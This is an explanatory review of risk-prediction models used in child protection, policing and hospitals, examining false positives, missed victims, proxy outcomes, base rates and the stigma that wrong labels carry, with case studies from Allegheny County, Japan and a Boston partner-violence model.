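# Human review of risk-prediction models in social services: false positives, missed victims and professional judgement

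## What the models do and how they can be wrong

Risk-prediction models in social services are statistical models that use records about a person or family to estimate whether someone is suffering abuse or is likely to come to harm. Child protection agencies, police forces and hospitals use or test them. The models produce a risk score, which may be a probability, a rank (such as 1 to 20) or a level (such as low or high). A professional normally receives the score and decides what to do.

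Much of the research concerns a single decision at child protection hotlines. When a teacher or neighbour, for example, calls with a worry about a child, a worker records the allegation, looks up what the agency already knows about the family and runs a model that produces a risk score. The worker then recommends whether to send the report on for investigation (screen it in) or close it without one (screen it out). American agencies receive about four million such calls a year and their staff have minutes to decide on each, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment with one of these models. In a Colorado county that researchers visited for *Sibyl* (2021), a team spent five to ten minutes on a referral and decided after one or two minutes of discussion.

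Mistakes at this point are common. Grimon and Mills calculate from Californian records for 2014 to 2019 that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

### Predicting harm and detecting abuse

Police officers face a similar choice when they attend a domestic violence call. They have to judge how likely the partner is to attack again and how much protection the victim therefore needs. The best-known example of a system that helps with this is Spain's VioGén, which gives officers a risk level for each case. In hospitals, the question is more often whether abuse has already occurred. Software searches the patient's record for possible signs of abuse and alerts the doctor or nurse. These signs include a fracture in a baby who cannot yet walk, or a series of emergency visits that might point to intimate partner violence (physical,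 sexual or psychological abuse by a current or former partner).

Some models predict future harm, and others try to identify abuse that is already happening. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, make the same distinction between prognostic and diagnostic tasks. A diagnostic task has a true answer that someone could in principle find out, while a prognostic task involves uncertainty that no amount of skill can remove, so any forecaster, human or machine, will sometimes be wrong.

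This affects what counts as an error. If a hospital alert marks a child whose fracture came from an ordinary fall, the alert is factually wrong, even if nobody ever establishes the cause. But when a model rates a family as high-risk and no harm follows, the estimate may still have been sound, because at a risk of one in three, two in three such families come to no harm. Somebody may also have stepped in and prevented the harm.

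A hotline allegation concerns what may be happening now, while the best-known hotline model, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts what may happen over the next two years. *AI Mismatches* (2025) lists this as a mismatch between the model's prediction and the needs of workers, who concentrate on the child's immediate safety. But workers focused on the current allegation may need a longer view for that reason, and the county meant the score to help when the call itself is vague or inconclusive.

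### The two kinds of error

Whatever the task, everyone whom a model scores falls into one of four cells. The letters stand for the number of people in each.

| | True case | Not a case |
|---|---|---|
| Model marks the person | True positive (a) | False positive (b) |
| Model does not mark the person | False negative, or missed victim (c) | True negative (d) |

A false positive is a person or family marked as a likely case of abuse or harm when it is not one. A false negative, or missed victim, is a person who is being abused or will be harmed and whom the model does not mark. Four measures follow from the table:

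- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model marks, a / (a + c).
- Specificity is the share of people who are not cases and whom the model leaves unmarked, d / (b + d).
- The base rate is the share of true cases among all the people scored, (a + c) / (a + b + c + d).
- Positive predictive value is the share of marked people who are true cases, a / (a + b).

Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the agency chooses the threshold at or above which it flags a case or begins a set response. Lowering the threshold identifies more victims but also flags more families in which nothing is wrong, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed victims and false positives requires a better model or better information from another source.

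Developers often summarise a model's accuracy with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient for comparing models, but it does not show how many of the families an agency marks will be false positives, which depends heavily on the base rate. Where true cases are rare, the non-cases are so numerous that even a low error rate among them can produce more false positives than true ones. Even among children already named in reports to Allegheny County between 2010 and 2014, only about 9% entered foster care or another placement within two years, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

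The same table can describe the professional's decisions as well as the model's marks. The two sets of errors need not match, because a supervisor may close a report that the model marked or investigate one that it did not. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) count false positives and false negatives in the screening decisions, which they judge by whether the child was then removed from home.

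### How the Allegheny tool works

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It was the first automated predictive risk model used to support child protection decisions. Hotline staff could already look up a family's past in the county's data warehouse, but they had little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and the county could not tell whether they had looked. An older version of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page cites an analysis which found that staff had screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means the model's own ranking, in which case the figures show that workers disagreed with the model but are only indirect evidence that the workers were wrong.

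Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the state defines it, and the tool's score plays no part in those cases. Staff have discretion over the other reports, which mainly allege neglect and made up 85% of those Rittenhouse and colleagues studied.

For a report of this second kind, the call screener records the allegation, checks the names against the data warehouse and runs the tool. The warehouse links 21 sources, including child protection files, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and county jail bookings. The model uses records on the children, their parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. It does not use race. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 past referrals and about 800 items of data. For each child in the home, the model estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court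 will order the child's removal within two years. Removal is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the harm itself.

The screener sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest among the children in the home. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the first version of the software sorted the estimated probabilities into twenty equal-sized bands. A 20 therefore meant that a child ranked in the top 5 percent, not that the child was nearly certain to enter foster care. Because the highest score is used, a family with five children also has five chances of getting a high one.

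At the two ends of the scale the number disappears and a default takes its place. The rules have changed over the years; Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, gives them as follows:

| Score | Further condition | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Screen in |
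| 1–12 | All children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Screen out |
| Any other case | None | The number | None |

The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor makes the final decision. The supervisor has to go through a separate override process to screen out a high-risk report, as *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes from observations of the office at work. Low-risk reports are screened out by default, but a screener can recommend investigating one without special approval. Once the county has decided to investigate, neither the investigator who visits the home nor any later caseworker sees the score, so it cannot directly influence their judgement of the family.

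The county used the first version until November 2018 and replaced it in December with a second version that used different data and a different target outcome. The first version had also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the developers dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. A third version followed in July 2019.

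The tool was still in use in 2026. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes it in the present tense, without a version number. In an article published in July 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues call version 3 the most recent, but they used the same words in their 2023 working paper, so a later update is possible. That working paper, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), discloses that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, which matters when weighing the evidence.

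One of the main criticisms concerns the choice of data. Public records cover people who use public services, so a parent who pays privately for therapy does not appear in the county's mental health files. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports an objection from Gerchick and colleagues that presence in such records may indicate poverty more than danger, so the tool may direct extra scrutiny at poor families. The developers respond that the data make the predictions more accurate. Both claims can be true, and greater accuracy does not settle whether the extra scrutiny is fair.

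### Checklists, structured judgement and machine-learned models

Allegheny was unusual in going straight from unaided judgement to a machine-learned model. About two thirds of US states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a family of assessment forms, and most of the others have their own checklists.

A worker using a fixed-point checklist answers a short set of questions, each answer is worth a preset number of points, and the total gives the risk level. Structured professional judgement also starts from a list of factors that research has linked to violence or abuse, but the professional rates each factor, weighs them together and decides the level of risk without a formula. The Spousal Assault Risk Assessment guide works this way. For a machine-learned model, a computer derives the weights from past cases and usually collects the inputs automatically, often hundreds of them.

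A machine-learned model can be more like a checklist than its name suggests. The second and third versions of Allegheny's tool use LASSO, a form of regression that gives each input a weight and sets many of the weights to zero. The similar tool that Grimon and Mills tested also uses LASSO, because the more complex methods its developers considered would have taken too long to run. The resulting score is a weighted sum, like a checklist total. The two differ mainly in how many factors they include, where the weights come from and who enters the data.

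Allegheny's human services department argues that manual forms leave out relevant factors because they must be short, contain subjective items, are easy to fill in wrongly and are almost never tested on local families. It also cites a Californian comparison of a predictive model with the Structured Decision Making risk form. Of the 7% of children whom the model rated "very high risk", 74.9% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the form rated highest. For later substantiated allegations of abuse, the figures were 33.0% and 12.8%. However, Putnam-Hornstein led the comparison, and the Californian model closely followed Allegheny's, which was designed to predict foster care placement, so its lead on that outcome is unsurprising and the result for substantiated abuse is more informative.

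Checklists still have one clear advantage in that a worker can see where the total came from. After five years with the Allegheny tool, the screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed did not know which data went into a score or how much each item counted.

### The person in the loop

Arrangements in which a person sees the model's output and makes the decision are called "human in the loop". *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann et al., 2026) instead uses "algorithm-in-the-loop", which puts the professional at the centre and treats the score as an addition. An override is a professional's decision that differs from what the score or its default recommends.

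Agencies have several reasons to keep a person involved in the decision. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) rules out full automation on legal, ethical and safety grounds. Grimon and Mills could not include a group of families in their study for whom the algorithm alone decided, because that was neither legal nor practical. The worker also has the caller's account and can ring back with questions, whereas a model uses only the data it is given. The worker can consider whether an investigation would help the child, which the score does not measure. A family at high risk that already has intensive support may gain less from another visit than a family at moderate risk whose circumstances have just worsened.

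None of this guarantees better decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical models predicted outcomes better than experts, and more recent studies in which people given a model's predictions still did worse than the model alone. They describe two opposite ways a person and a model can fail together.

Automation bias means following a model's output despite available information that it is wrong. It can cause an error of omission, as when a nurse overlooks signs of abuse because no alert appeared, or an error of commission, as when a screener sends an investigator because of a high score that the caller's account contradicts. Time pressure and complicated tasks make it worse, and hotline work involves both. Algorithm aversion means disregarding a model's output even where it would improve the decision. People become more prone to it after seeing a model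 repeat the same mistake, and less prone when they have some control over the model. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic work, such as reading cockpit instruments or medical tests, and algorithm aversion in forecasting. If the same pattern holds in social services, hospital staff may rely too heavily on alerts and hotline workers may trust scores too little, though this is a guess from other fields.

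Workers may override a score for reasons other than aversion to the model. Allegheny never expected its workers to follow the score every time, because the risk of removal is only one factor in deciding whether to investigate. A worker may think the score is accurate and still close the report because an investigator visited the same family last week. A high rate of agreement is just as ambiguous, because workers may be deferring to the model or reaching the same view independently. Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which the score is known to be wrong, or an independent record of what happened to the child.

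## Choosing what to predict and counting the errors

Independent records of what happened to a child are scarce. Most abuse takes place at home, among people with reasons to hide it, and the victim may be too young or too frightened to describe it. A model needs thousands of past cases with a known result, so its developers look for an event that an institution consistently recorded. Institutions mostly keep good records of their own activity, such as court orders, new reports, police visits and enrolments in a support programme. Developers choose one of these as the proxy outcome, and the model estimates the chance of that event.

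### What each proxy leaves out

The common proxies all miss some harm, and all count some things that are not harm.

| Proxy outcome | Harm it leaves out | What it can count besides harm |
|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered removal to foster care | Abuse that nobody investigated or could prove, or that ended without a removal | Differences between caseworkers and between judges |
| Repeat report to a hotline | Abuse that nobody outside the home notices | Mistaken or malicious calls; families whom many professionals see |
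| Repeat police call | Violence that the victim does not report | Victims who trust the police enough to call again; homes where neighbours can hear |
| Enrolment in a hospital abuse programme | Victims who never disclose, or who decline help | Hospital visits from before the abuse began |
| Diagnosis code for abuse | Abuse that the clinician did not ask about or did not code | Coding errors |

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score did not necessarily mean serious abuse or neglect. For example, separated parents who report each other every few months could score high even if their children were safe. Removal is a much better sign of serious harm than a repeat report, because an investigator has to find a danger, the agency has to ask for an order and a judge has to grant it.

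Removal is still a decision by the system the score is supposed to improve. If caseworkers and judges in the training years removed poor children more readily than better-off children in the same danger, the model's scores will reproduce that difference. Removal also depends on whether there is another way to keep the child safe. A child whose abuser moves out after the investigation may stay at home and count as a non-case.

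The time window also affects which outcomes are counted. Allegheny's tool predicts two years ahead, but according to the county's summary of research, one evaluation of the tool counted removals only up to 180 days after the report, and Rittenhouse and colleagues counted those within three months of the agency opening a case. A removal eighteen months after the report would normally count as a correct prediction by the model but go uncounted in both studies.

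The choice of proxy can more than double a model's apparent accuracy. For the children whom the Californian model rated "very high risk", the positive predictive value is 75% if the outcome is foster care, 33% if it is a substantiated allegation of abuse and 30% if it is three additional reports, but none of these figures is the share of children who were being hurt.

Models of domestic violence have similar trouble with police and court data. In *Harnessing Machine Learning in Tackling Domestic Violence*, Hui, Constantino and Lee (2023) reviewed 22 studies. Five had victimisation or repeat victimisation as the outcome, and two concerned offenders and reoffending. One study used more than 18,000 court appearances to forecast which people charged with domestic violence would be dangerous later. Hui and colleagues note that some courts still keep records on paper, and that lenient magistrates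 and unsystematic police note-taking leave cases out of the data. These gaps are unlikely to be random. If officers in one district write up incidents more fully than officers in another, residents of the first district will look more violent in the data.

Some systems use the agency's own past decisions as the outcome. In the Japanese prefecture of Mie, child protection staff have an AI system that shows how often the authorities took children into temporary custody in similar past cases. In February 2022 it gave 39% for a small girl whose nursery had reported suspected abuse. She died in May 2023. Kishimoto and Kudo (2025) report in *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* that staff had decided against custody the day before the figure appeared, although press coverage gave the impression that they had left her at home because of it. They also report that nobody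 updated the figure in the following fifteen months. The 39% reflected past custody decisions, including any mistaken ones, rather than the chance that the girl would be seriously harmed.

Hospitals have a diagnosis code for abuse by a partner, which seems a more direct record, but in one study the codes missed most of the visits that a search of clinical notes found. Tabaie, Zeidan and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Technique to Identify Intimate Partner Violence in a Hospital Setting*, tested the codes on 1,064,735 visits to the emergency department of an American trauma centre, and the codes picked out 1,404. The researchers then searched the clinical notes for 72 phrases such as "assault by spouse", after filtering out denials and references to past abuse. This search found 7,399 visits, only 96 of which the codes had also picked out.

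The codes were also mostly wrong among the patients whose charts were checked. A reviewer read the charts of 199 coded patients who also appeared in the hospital's trauma registry and could confirm partner violence in 16 of them (8%). The reviewer confirmed 99.5% of 1,798 visits that the phrase search had found. The registry patients may not be typical of everyone with a code, and the reviewer knew the purpose of the study. The team also read no charts from the million or so visits that neither method had picked out, so the number of victims missed by both is unknown. Even so, these codes would have been poor examples for training a model.

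### A hospital model of partner violence

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and at MIT used enrolment in a support programme instead (Gu, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence*). They started from 841 women who had enrolled in the domestic abuse centre of a large American teaching hospital in 2017–2019 or 2021–2022, either on their own initiative or because a clinician referred them. The team left out 2020 because the pandemic had reduced reporting and changed the pattern of injuries.

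The researchers chose 5,212 other female patients for comparison, about six for each enrolled woman, from the same five-year age bands and with similar race and ethnicity. They matched the women this way so that the model would not simply learn which demographic groups enrol most often. They excluded women with any diagnosis code for abuse from this comparison group.

The team built three models. One used structured data such as diagnoses, medication, vital signs, scans and past visits. Another used the text of clinical notes, which a language model had converted into numbers. The third combined the two. Each produced a new estimate on every day a patient had contact with the hospital. To keep the answer out of the inputs, the researchers deleted diagnoses that directly indicate abuse and the section of each radiology report giving the reason for the scan, which may mention an assault. They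 trained the models on 80% of the patients and tested them on the other 20%.

The combined model had an AUC of 0.88 on the test patients, compared with 0.87 for notes alone and 0.85 for structured data alone. It also reached 0.88 on women who enrolled at the same hospital in 2023. The AUC was lower for women who enrolled at a second hospital in the same network (0.82) and for women at the first hospital who had a diagnosis of abuse but had never enrolled (0.84). At a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error, sensitivity and specificity were both above 73%.

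The 0.84 is probably the most useful of these figures, because it comes from a different proxy. A model that had only learned to recognise women who seek help should have done much worse on women who had not enrolled. But a woman with a diagnosis of abuse has usually told somebody, or a clinician has noticed, so this group still leaves out victims nobody has recognised. If the codes at this hospital were as unreliable as those Tabaie and colleagues checked, the result would also be hard to interpret.

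Among the women who enrolled in 2023, the combined model reportedly marked 80.6% in advance, on average 3.7 years before they enrolled (median 4.6 years). The structured-data model marked fewer, 68%, but with a longer average lead of 4.0 years. Detection before 2017 was impossible because the hospital data began that year.

These lead times warrant more caution than the AUC. Gu and colleagues counted every visit by an enrolled woman as a case, including visits years before she enrolled, and the records do not show when the abuse began. If the model flagged a woman in 2018 and she enrolled in 2023, that counts as early detection whether the violence was already happening, had happened with an earlier partner or had not yet started.

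A patient who visits often also has many chances to be marked. If a woman who is not a victim had a 27% chance of being marked at each visit, and the visits were independent, she would have a 79% chance of being marked at least once in five visits. Real visits by the same person are far from independent, since most of her history stays the same, so the true figure is presumably lower. The 80.6% should be compared with the share of control patients whom the model marked at least once, but the main article does not report that share.

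The researchers acknowledge that victims who are reluctant to disclose or seek help are underrepresented in the training data. The true share of victims among the hospital's patients is unknown, so the share in the study may not match it, and the researchers want the model carefully tested on the general population of female patients before any clinical use. They also note that medical records may be incomplete, inconsistent or biased in what clinicians choose to document. They left out individual demographic data to avoid a biased model, although earlier work had found such data useful.

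Their analysis of the structured-data model illustrates the worry about records. Mental health disorders, chest pain, painkillers, frequent scans of the arms and hands, and living in a deprived area were associated with higher scores. Frequent mammograms and cervical screening were associated with lower scores. The researchers suggest that women who attend screening have better access to care and may be less afraid of seeking it. If so, the scores partly reflect who gets regular health care, and the model may be more likely to miss victims who attend screening regularly.

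Gu and colleagues want the score to prompt a sensitive conversation and an offer of support, not to serve as a diagnosis. Neither the conversation nor the offer requires the patient to disclose anything.

### The counts for 10,000 patients

How many women a hospital's staff would approach, and how many of those women would be victims, depends on the base rate as well as on the model. If s is sensitivity, c is specificity and p is the base rate, then

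positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)).

Suppose the hospital scores 10,000 patients once each, 5% of them are victims, and the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 73%. The model then marks 365 of the 500 victims and misses 135. It also wrongly marks 27% of the 9,500 other patients, which is 2,565. Staff would have 2,930 marked patients, about one in eight of whom would be a victim.

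| Base rate | Victims | Victims marked | Victims missed | Others marked | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (illustrative) | 500 | 365 | 135 | 2,565 | 12.5% |
| 13.9% (the study's own mix) | 1,389 | 1,014 | 375 | 2,325 | 30.4% |
| 20% (illustrative) | 2,000 | 1,460 | 540 | 2,160 | 40.3% |

The 5% and 20% are assumptions chosen to show the effect. The 13.9% results from the researchers' decision to match about six controls to each enrolled woman, so it is not an estimate of how common partner violence is. The model is equally good in all three rows.

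Even in the first row, a mark raises the chance that a patient is a victim from 5% to 12.5%, because it multiplies the odds by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. For an unmarked patient, the chance falls to 1.9%. Whether a one-in-eight chance is high enough depends on what staff do with a mark and on how much worse it is to miss a victim than to approach someone who is not one.

A hospital's model would need a specificity of about 96% for half of the patients it marks to be victims, assuming a 5% base rate and the same sensitivity. Raising the threshold alone would not achieve this, because it would also lower the sensitivity.

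The right base rate depends on what the hospital wants to detect. Gu and colleagues cite an official estimate that more than one in three American women experience partner violence in their lifetime, but far fewer are experiencing it when they visit a hospital. At the trauma centre that Tabaie and colleagues studied, 1.5% of emergency patients had partner violence recorded in the notes from a visit. At that rate, the positive predictive value would be about 4%. The 1.5% is best read as a minimum, since it covers only what clinicians wrote down, and it includes male patients. A hospital therefore has to decide first whether it is looking for any history of abuse, abuse in the past year or the cause of today's injury.

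The base rate also affects the displayed probabilities. Gu and colleagues adjusted their model's output so that a score of, say, 30% would mean a 30% chance of partner violence. If victims are rarer among the patients a hospital scores than among those used to make the adjustment, the model will show probabilities that are too high until somebody adjusts it again.

### Errors that the records cannot show

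These counts depend on the 73% figures being accurate, but agencies and hospitals can only measure sensitivity and specificity against the outcomes they have recorded.

In child protection, the largest gap comes from screening. When a worker screens out a report, nobody visits the family, and a court rarely removes a child whom nobody has visited. The file then shows no removal, whether or not the child was safe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

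Relying on an agency's own records can distort an evaluation, as an invented example shows. A hotline receives 1,000 reports, and 100 of them concern children who are being abused. Workers investigate 500 reports, including 70 of those 100. The files on the other 30 abused children are closed, and unless someone reports them again, they look like non-cases. Suppose a new model flags 24 of those 30. An evaluation based on the agency's records would count all 24 as false positives, although they are abused children whom the workers missed. Some missed children are identified after a later report, as the Californian records of earlier uninvestigated reports show.

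The gap also affects training, because Allegheny County can observe whether an investigation ends in removal only for families it investigated. Some of the reports closed without investigation will have looked as serious in the data as the investigated ones, but the worker learned something on the call that was a good reason to close them, perhaps that the caller had confused two families. For these reports, the model extrapolates from families who differ in ways the data do not capture.

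Successful help can make a justified warning look like an error. If a high score leads to an investigation and then to support that makes the home safe, the child stays with the family and the records show a false positive. An evaluator who looks only at removals cannot tell that family from one that was never in danger.

Hospital data have a similar weakness. The 5,212 control patients in the partner violence study had no abuse code, but some were almost certainly victims who had told nobody. Suppose one in ten were, or 521 women, and the model flagged them at the same 73% rate as the known victims. If each woman was scored once, the study would have counted about 1,407 false positives, but 380 of them would be victims the model had correctly flagged. The model's true specificity would then be 78% rather than the measured 73%.

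That correction makes the model look better because it assumes that hidden victims resemble known ones. If women who stay silent also avoid doctors, the model would mark fewer of them, and its true sensitivity among all victims would be lower than measured. The study's data are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

Records from outside the agency can fill part of the gap. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone investigated the family, so their records also cover children whose reports the agency screened out. If the high-scoring children in that group later have more injuries than the low-scoring ones, the score is picking up some danger that workers missed. Grimon and Mills used hospital stays for injuries as an outcome in their Colorado experiment, alongside the agency's own screening decisions, according to the results table in the county's research summary.

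Hospital records are also a proxy. They include ordinary accidents and reveal little about neglect or emotional abuse that leaves no injury. Serious injuries are also rare, so a study needs many children to detect a difference. Hospital records are still useful because their errors come from a different source than those in removal data. A screening worker who closes a report too readily distorts the removal data but does not influence who arrives at an emergency department with a broken arm. A score that predicts both outcomes is therefore less likely to be predicting only the agency's usual decisions.

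A more direct check would be to investigate a random sample of the reports that workers would otherwise close. This would reveal missed victims who don't appear in existing records, but it would also intrude on families whom nobody had much reason to suspect.

### Japan's national child abuse tool

Japan tested a national tool and then held back its release. Child consultation centres, the local public offices that handle reports of abuse, dealt with about 215,000 such cases in fiscal year 2022. They can take a child into temporary custody, in principle for up to two months, and did so 29,860 times that year because of abuse. After several child deaths drew national attention, ministers decided in March 2019 to speed up work on an AI tool for judging how urgent a case was. The tool cost about one billion yen over several years.

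The developers trained the tool on about 5,000 abuse records. Staff would fill in 91 items about matters such as injuries and the parents' attitude. The tool would then return two scores from 0 to 100, one for the need for temporary custody and one for the likelihood of further abuse. It also listed the five items that had contributed most to each score.

A prototype was nearly complete by March 2024. That autumn, ten local governments supplied 100 past cases to test it. The organisers asked for a mix of abuse types, home circumstances and custody decisions. Staff at each centre acted out an emergency meeting, agreed on the answer to each item using what their office had known at the time, and entered the answers. Senior staff who regularly make custody decisions then said whether the scores seemed right. Nomura Research Institute's *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (2025), a report on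 digital technology in the centres, describes the test in detail.

| Senior staff's view of the score | Custody score (100 cases) | Further-abuse score (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 | 3 |

The staff could not say in the few remaining cases. Nomura counts 63 doubtful custody scores, while press reports gave 62, apparently because they left out the one case staff could not judge.

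The missing inputs explain many of the low scores. The form had no item for a newborn whose mother had not known she was pregnant and had given birth in the toilet at home. Weight loss from severe neglect counted only below a set medical cut-off. The form had no place to record that a child was visibly afraid of a parent, or was too delayed in development to ask for help. Other items were too coarse. A light scratch got the same tick as a set of old and new bruises, and one minor earlier report got the same tick as a string of serious ones. The form also left out facts that make a child safer, such as a grandparent who could take the child in, and staff gave this as one reason for scores that were too high.

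The test measured how often the tool's score matched the opinion of senior staff, who knew how their own office had handled the case. It did not measure how often the tool was wrong, although Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse*, reported that it was "incorrect in about 60 percent of cases". The staff may have been wrong in some of the 63 cases. They may also have disagreed among themselves, as Kishimoto and Kudo cite a 2020 survey in which only about a tenth of the centres using a risk assessment form did anything to keep ratings consistent. The organisers also selected the cases for variety, so the 63% is not an error rate that a centre would see in ordinary work.

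The organisers could have made a better comparison for the further-abuse score by checking it against what happened instead of asking for impressions. These were past cases, so many of the offices presumably knew whether the abuse had continued.

The decision not to release the tool still looks right. A low score is hard to defend, whatever later happened to the child, when the form has no place to record the fact that worried everyone in the room. Staff feared that such scores would mislead inexperienced colleagues in particular. Data entry was a smaller problem, as most staff thought they could fit it into an emergency meeting, except in the most urgent cases.

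The project had set three conditions for a national release: reasonably accurate scores, no low score for any high-risk case, and a workload that centres could manage. It judged that the tool failed the first two. Taken literally, the second condition requires a sensitivity of 100%, which no useful model of abuse has reached, and a tool with much better inputs would also have failed it.

Some outside experts blamed the small number of training records. Nomura concluded that more records or a better algorithm would not be enough unless the inputs changed. Adding items was not practical, because staff would have to fill them in during an emergency. Allegheny avoids this problem by drawing hundreds of items automatically from its data warehouse, but Japanese centres have trouble even obtaining data from municipalities.

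The Children and Families Agency, the national body responsible, described its decision as a postponement. It plans to base any later version on written case notes instead of ticked boxes. In the meantime, it is planning software to help with paperwork by transcribing and summarising interviews. In one study of eight groups of caseworkers, paperwork and enquiries together took up between 31% and 60% of their time. Nomura expects the interview records to be useful as training data in the long run, so the project may eventually lead back to risk prediction.

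The centres seem to want automatic transcription more than risk scores. In interviews with them, Accenture's *こども政策 DX 推進に関する中長期的な展望についての調査研究 報告書* (2026), a study for a government research programme, found strong demand for transcription. It also found that AI tools for calculating custody risk were already in use, presumably in local systems such as Mie's, but that their accuracy and usefulness were limited and staff made the final decision.

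In January 2026 the Children and Families Agency's *Notice of Procurement (Goods & Services)* (2026) invited bids to put "nationwide unified tools utilizing AI" for the centres on the government's cloud system, along with a renewed system for sharing information about children in need of protection. The notice does not describe the tools, but an earlier budget item for voice transcription had almost the same name, so they are probably the transcription software rather than a revived risk score. Bids were due by 27 March 2026 and the contract was to run until 31 March 2027, but it is unclear whether the agency has awarded it.

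## How a false positive stigmatises

In the example of 10,000 hospital patients, the model wrongly marked 2,565 women. A wrong mark does no harm until somebody reads it. Once the mark is in a record, other professionals may see it and treat the person differently. The person may then find out about the mark or sense the change, and avoid the services that keep the record. Experiments support the link between labels and treatment, and interviews support the person's later reactions, but most of this research concerns labels or investigations in general, not risk scores.

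In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word for an attribute that discredits a person in the eyes of others. He distinguished people whose discrediting attribute is already known from people who would lose standing if others learned of it. A parent whose high risk score is visible only to hotline staff has not yet lost standing, but could if the score became known. Labelling theorists add that a label can change how the labelled person behaves. Someone who expects rejection may hide problems or withdraw, and so miss available help.

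Allegheny County commissioned two academics, Dare and Gambrill, to review the ethics of its tool. Their *Ethical Analysis* (2017) listed several burdens of this kind. A family may suffer for conduct that never happens, other people may misunderstand what "at risk" means, and the burden may itself make the abuse more likely. But Dare and Gambrill also argued that these problems are not unique to models. Professionals already draw conclusions from a family's poverty and look for facts that confirm them, so the county should compare the model's harms with those of unaided judgement.

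Hospital research supports the point that professionals stigmatise without a model's help. Staff in many hospitals can flag a patient's file with a warning about behaviour. Edwell, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, examined 55,865 children's hospital encounters and found these flags more often on Black children's files than on white children's, particularly among children under eight. They suggest that staff may have been reacting to the family as much as to the child. *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*, a study of one emergency department, compared young people with similar scores on an aggression checklist and found that Black patients still had higher odds of a high-risk flag.

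### What a label does to the next reader

The best evidence that a label changes treatment comes from an experiment with an invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease. Researchers randomly gave 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about him, one in stigmatising language and one in neutral language. Readers of the stigmatising note had more negative attitudes towards him, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note, according to Goddu and colleagues' *Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019). Residents who read the stigmatising note also chose less intensive pain treatment, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, compared with 5.3 for those who read the neutral note.

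Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broken Records* (2018) reports that even readers who identified the language as stigmatising were more likely to treat the man's pain less aggressively. Residents also had more negative attitudes than students, so experience may not help either.

The two notes differed in their whole tone, whereas a risk model adds a number or a short flag, so experiments that change a single phrase are a closer match. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* describes work by Kelly and colleagues in which clinicians read about either a "substance abuser" or a person "having a substance use disorder". According to the summary in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025), those who read "substance abuser" were more likely to think the patient was to blame and deserved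 punishment instead of treatment.

None of these experiments tested a false label, because the patient had the condition described. A flag for likely child abuse might have a larger effect, since the accusation is more serious, or a smaller one if staff know that most such flags are wrong.

Labels can also be copied into later records. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that clinicians type only 18% of inpatient progress notes and import or copy most of the rest. If a doctor writes "possible abuse at home" after seeing an alert, a colleague who reads the copied phrase two years later probably won't know that it was based on a computer's prediction.

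### Parents marked as a danger to their child

In Allegheny the investigator never sees the score, so a false positive affects the family mainly by causing a visit that would not otherwise have happened. New York City uses its model later, when an investigation is already open. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes a tool that the city's Administration for Children's Services launched in 2018 to estimate the chance that a child will suffer severe harm. The agency uses the tool, which has 279 variables, to choose 200 to 300 open investigations a month for extra review. That is roughly one in twenty of the about 60,000 investigations it carries out each year.

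A New York family wrongly flagged as high risk is already under investigation, and the flag makes the investigation more intrusive. A senior specialist may tell the investigators to take steps they would have skipped, such as interviewing relatives or calling a teacher. Each interview or call also lets another person know that the agency is investigating the family.

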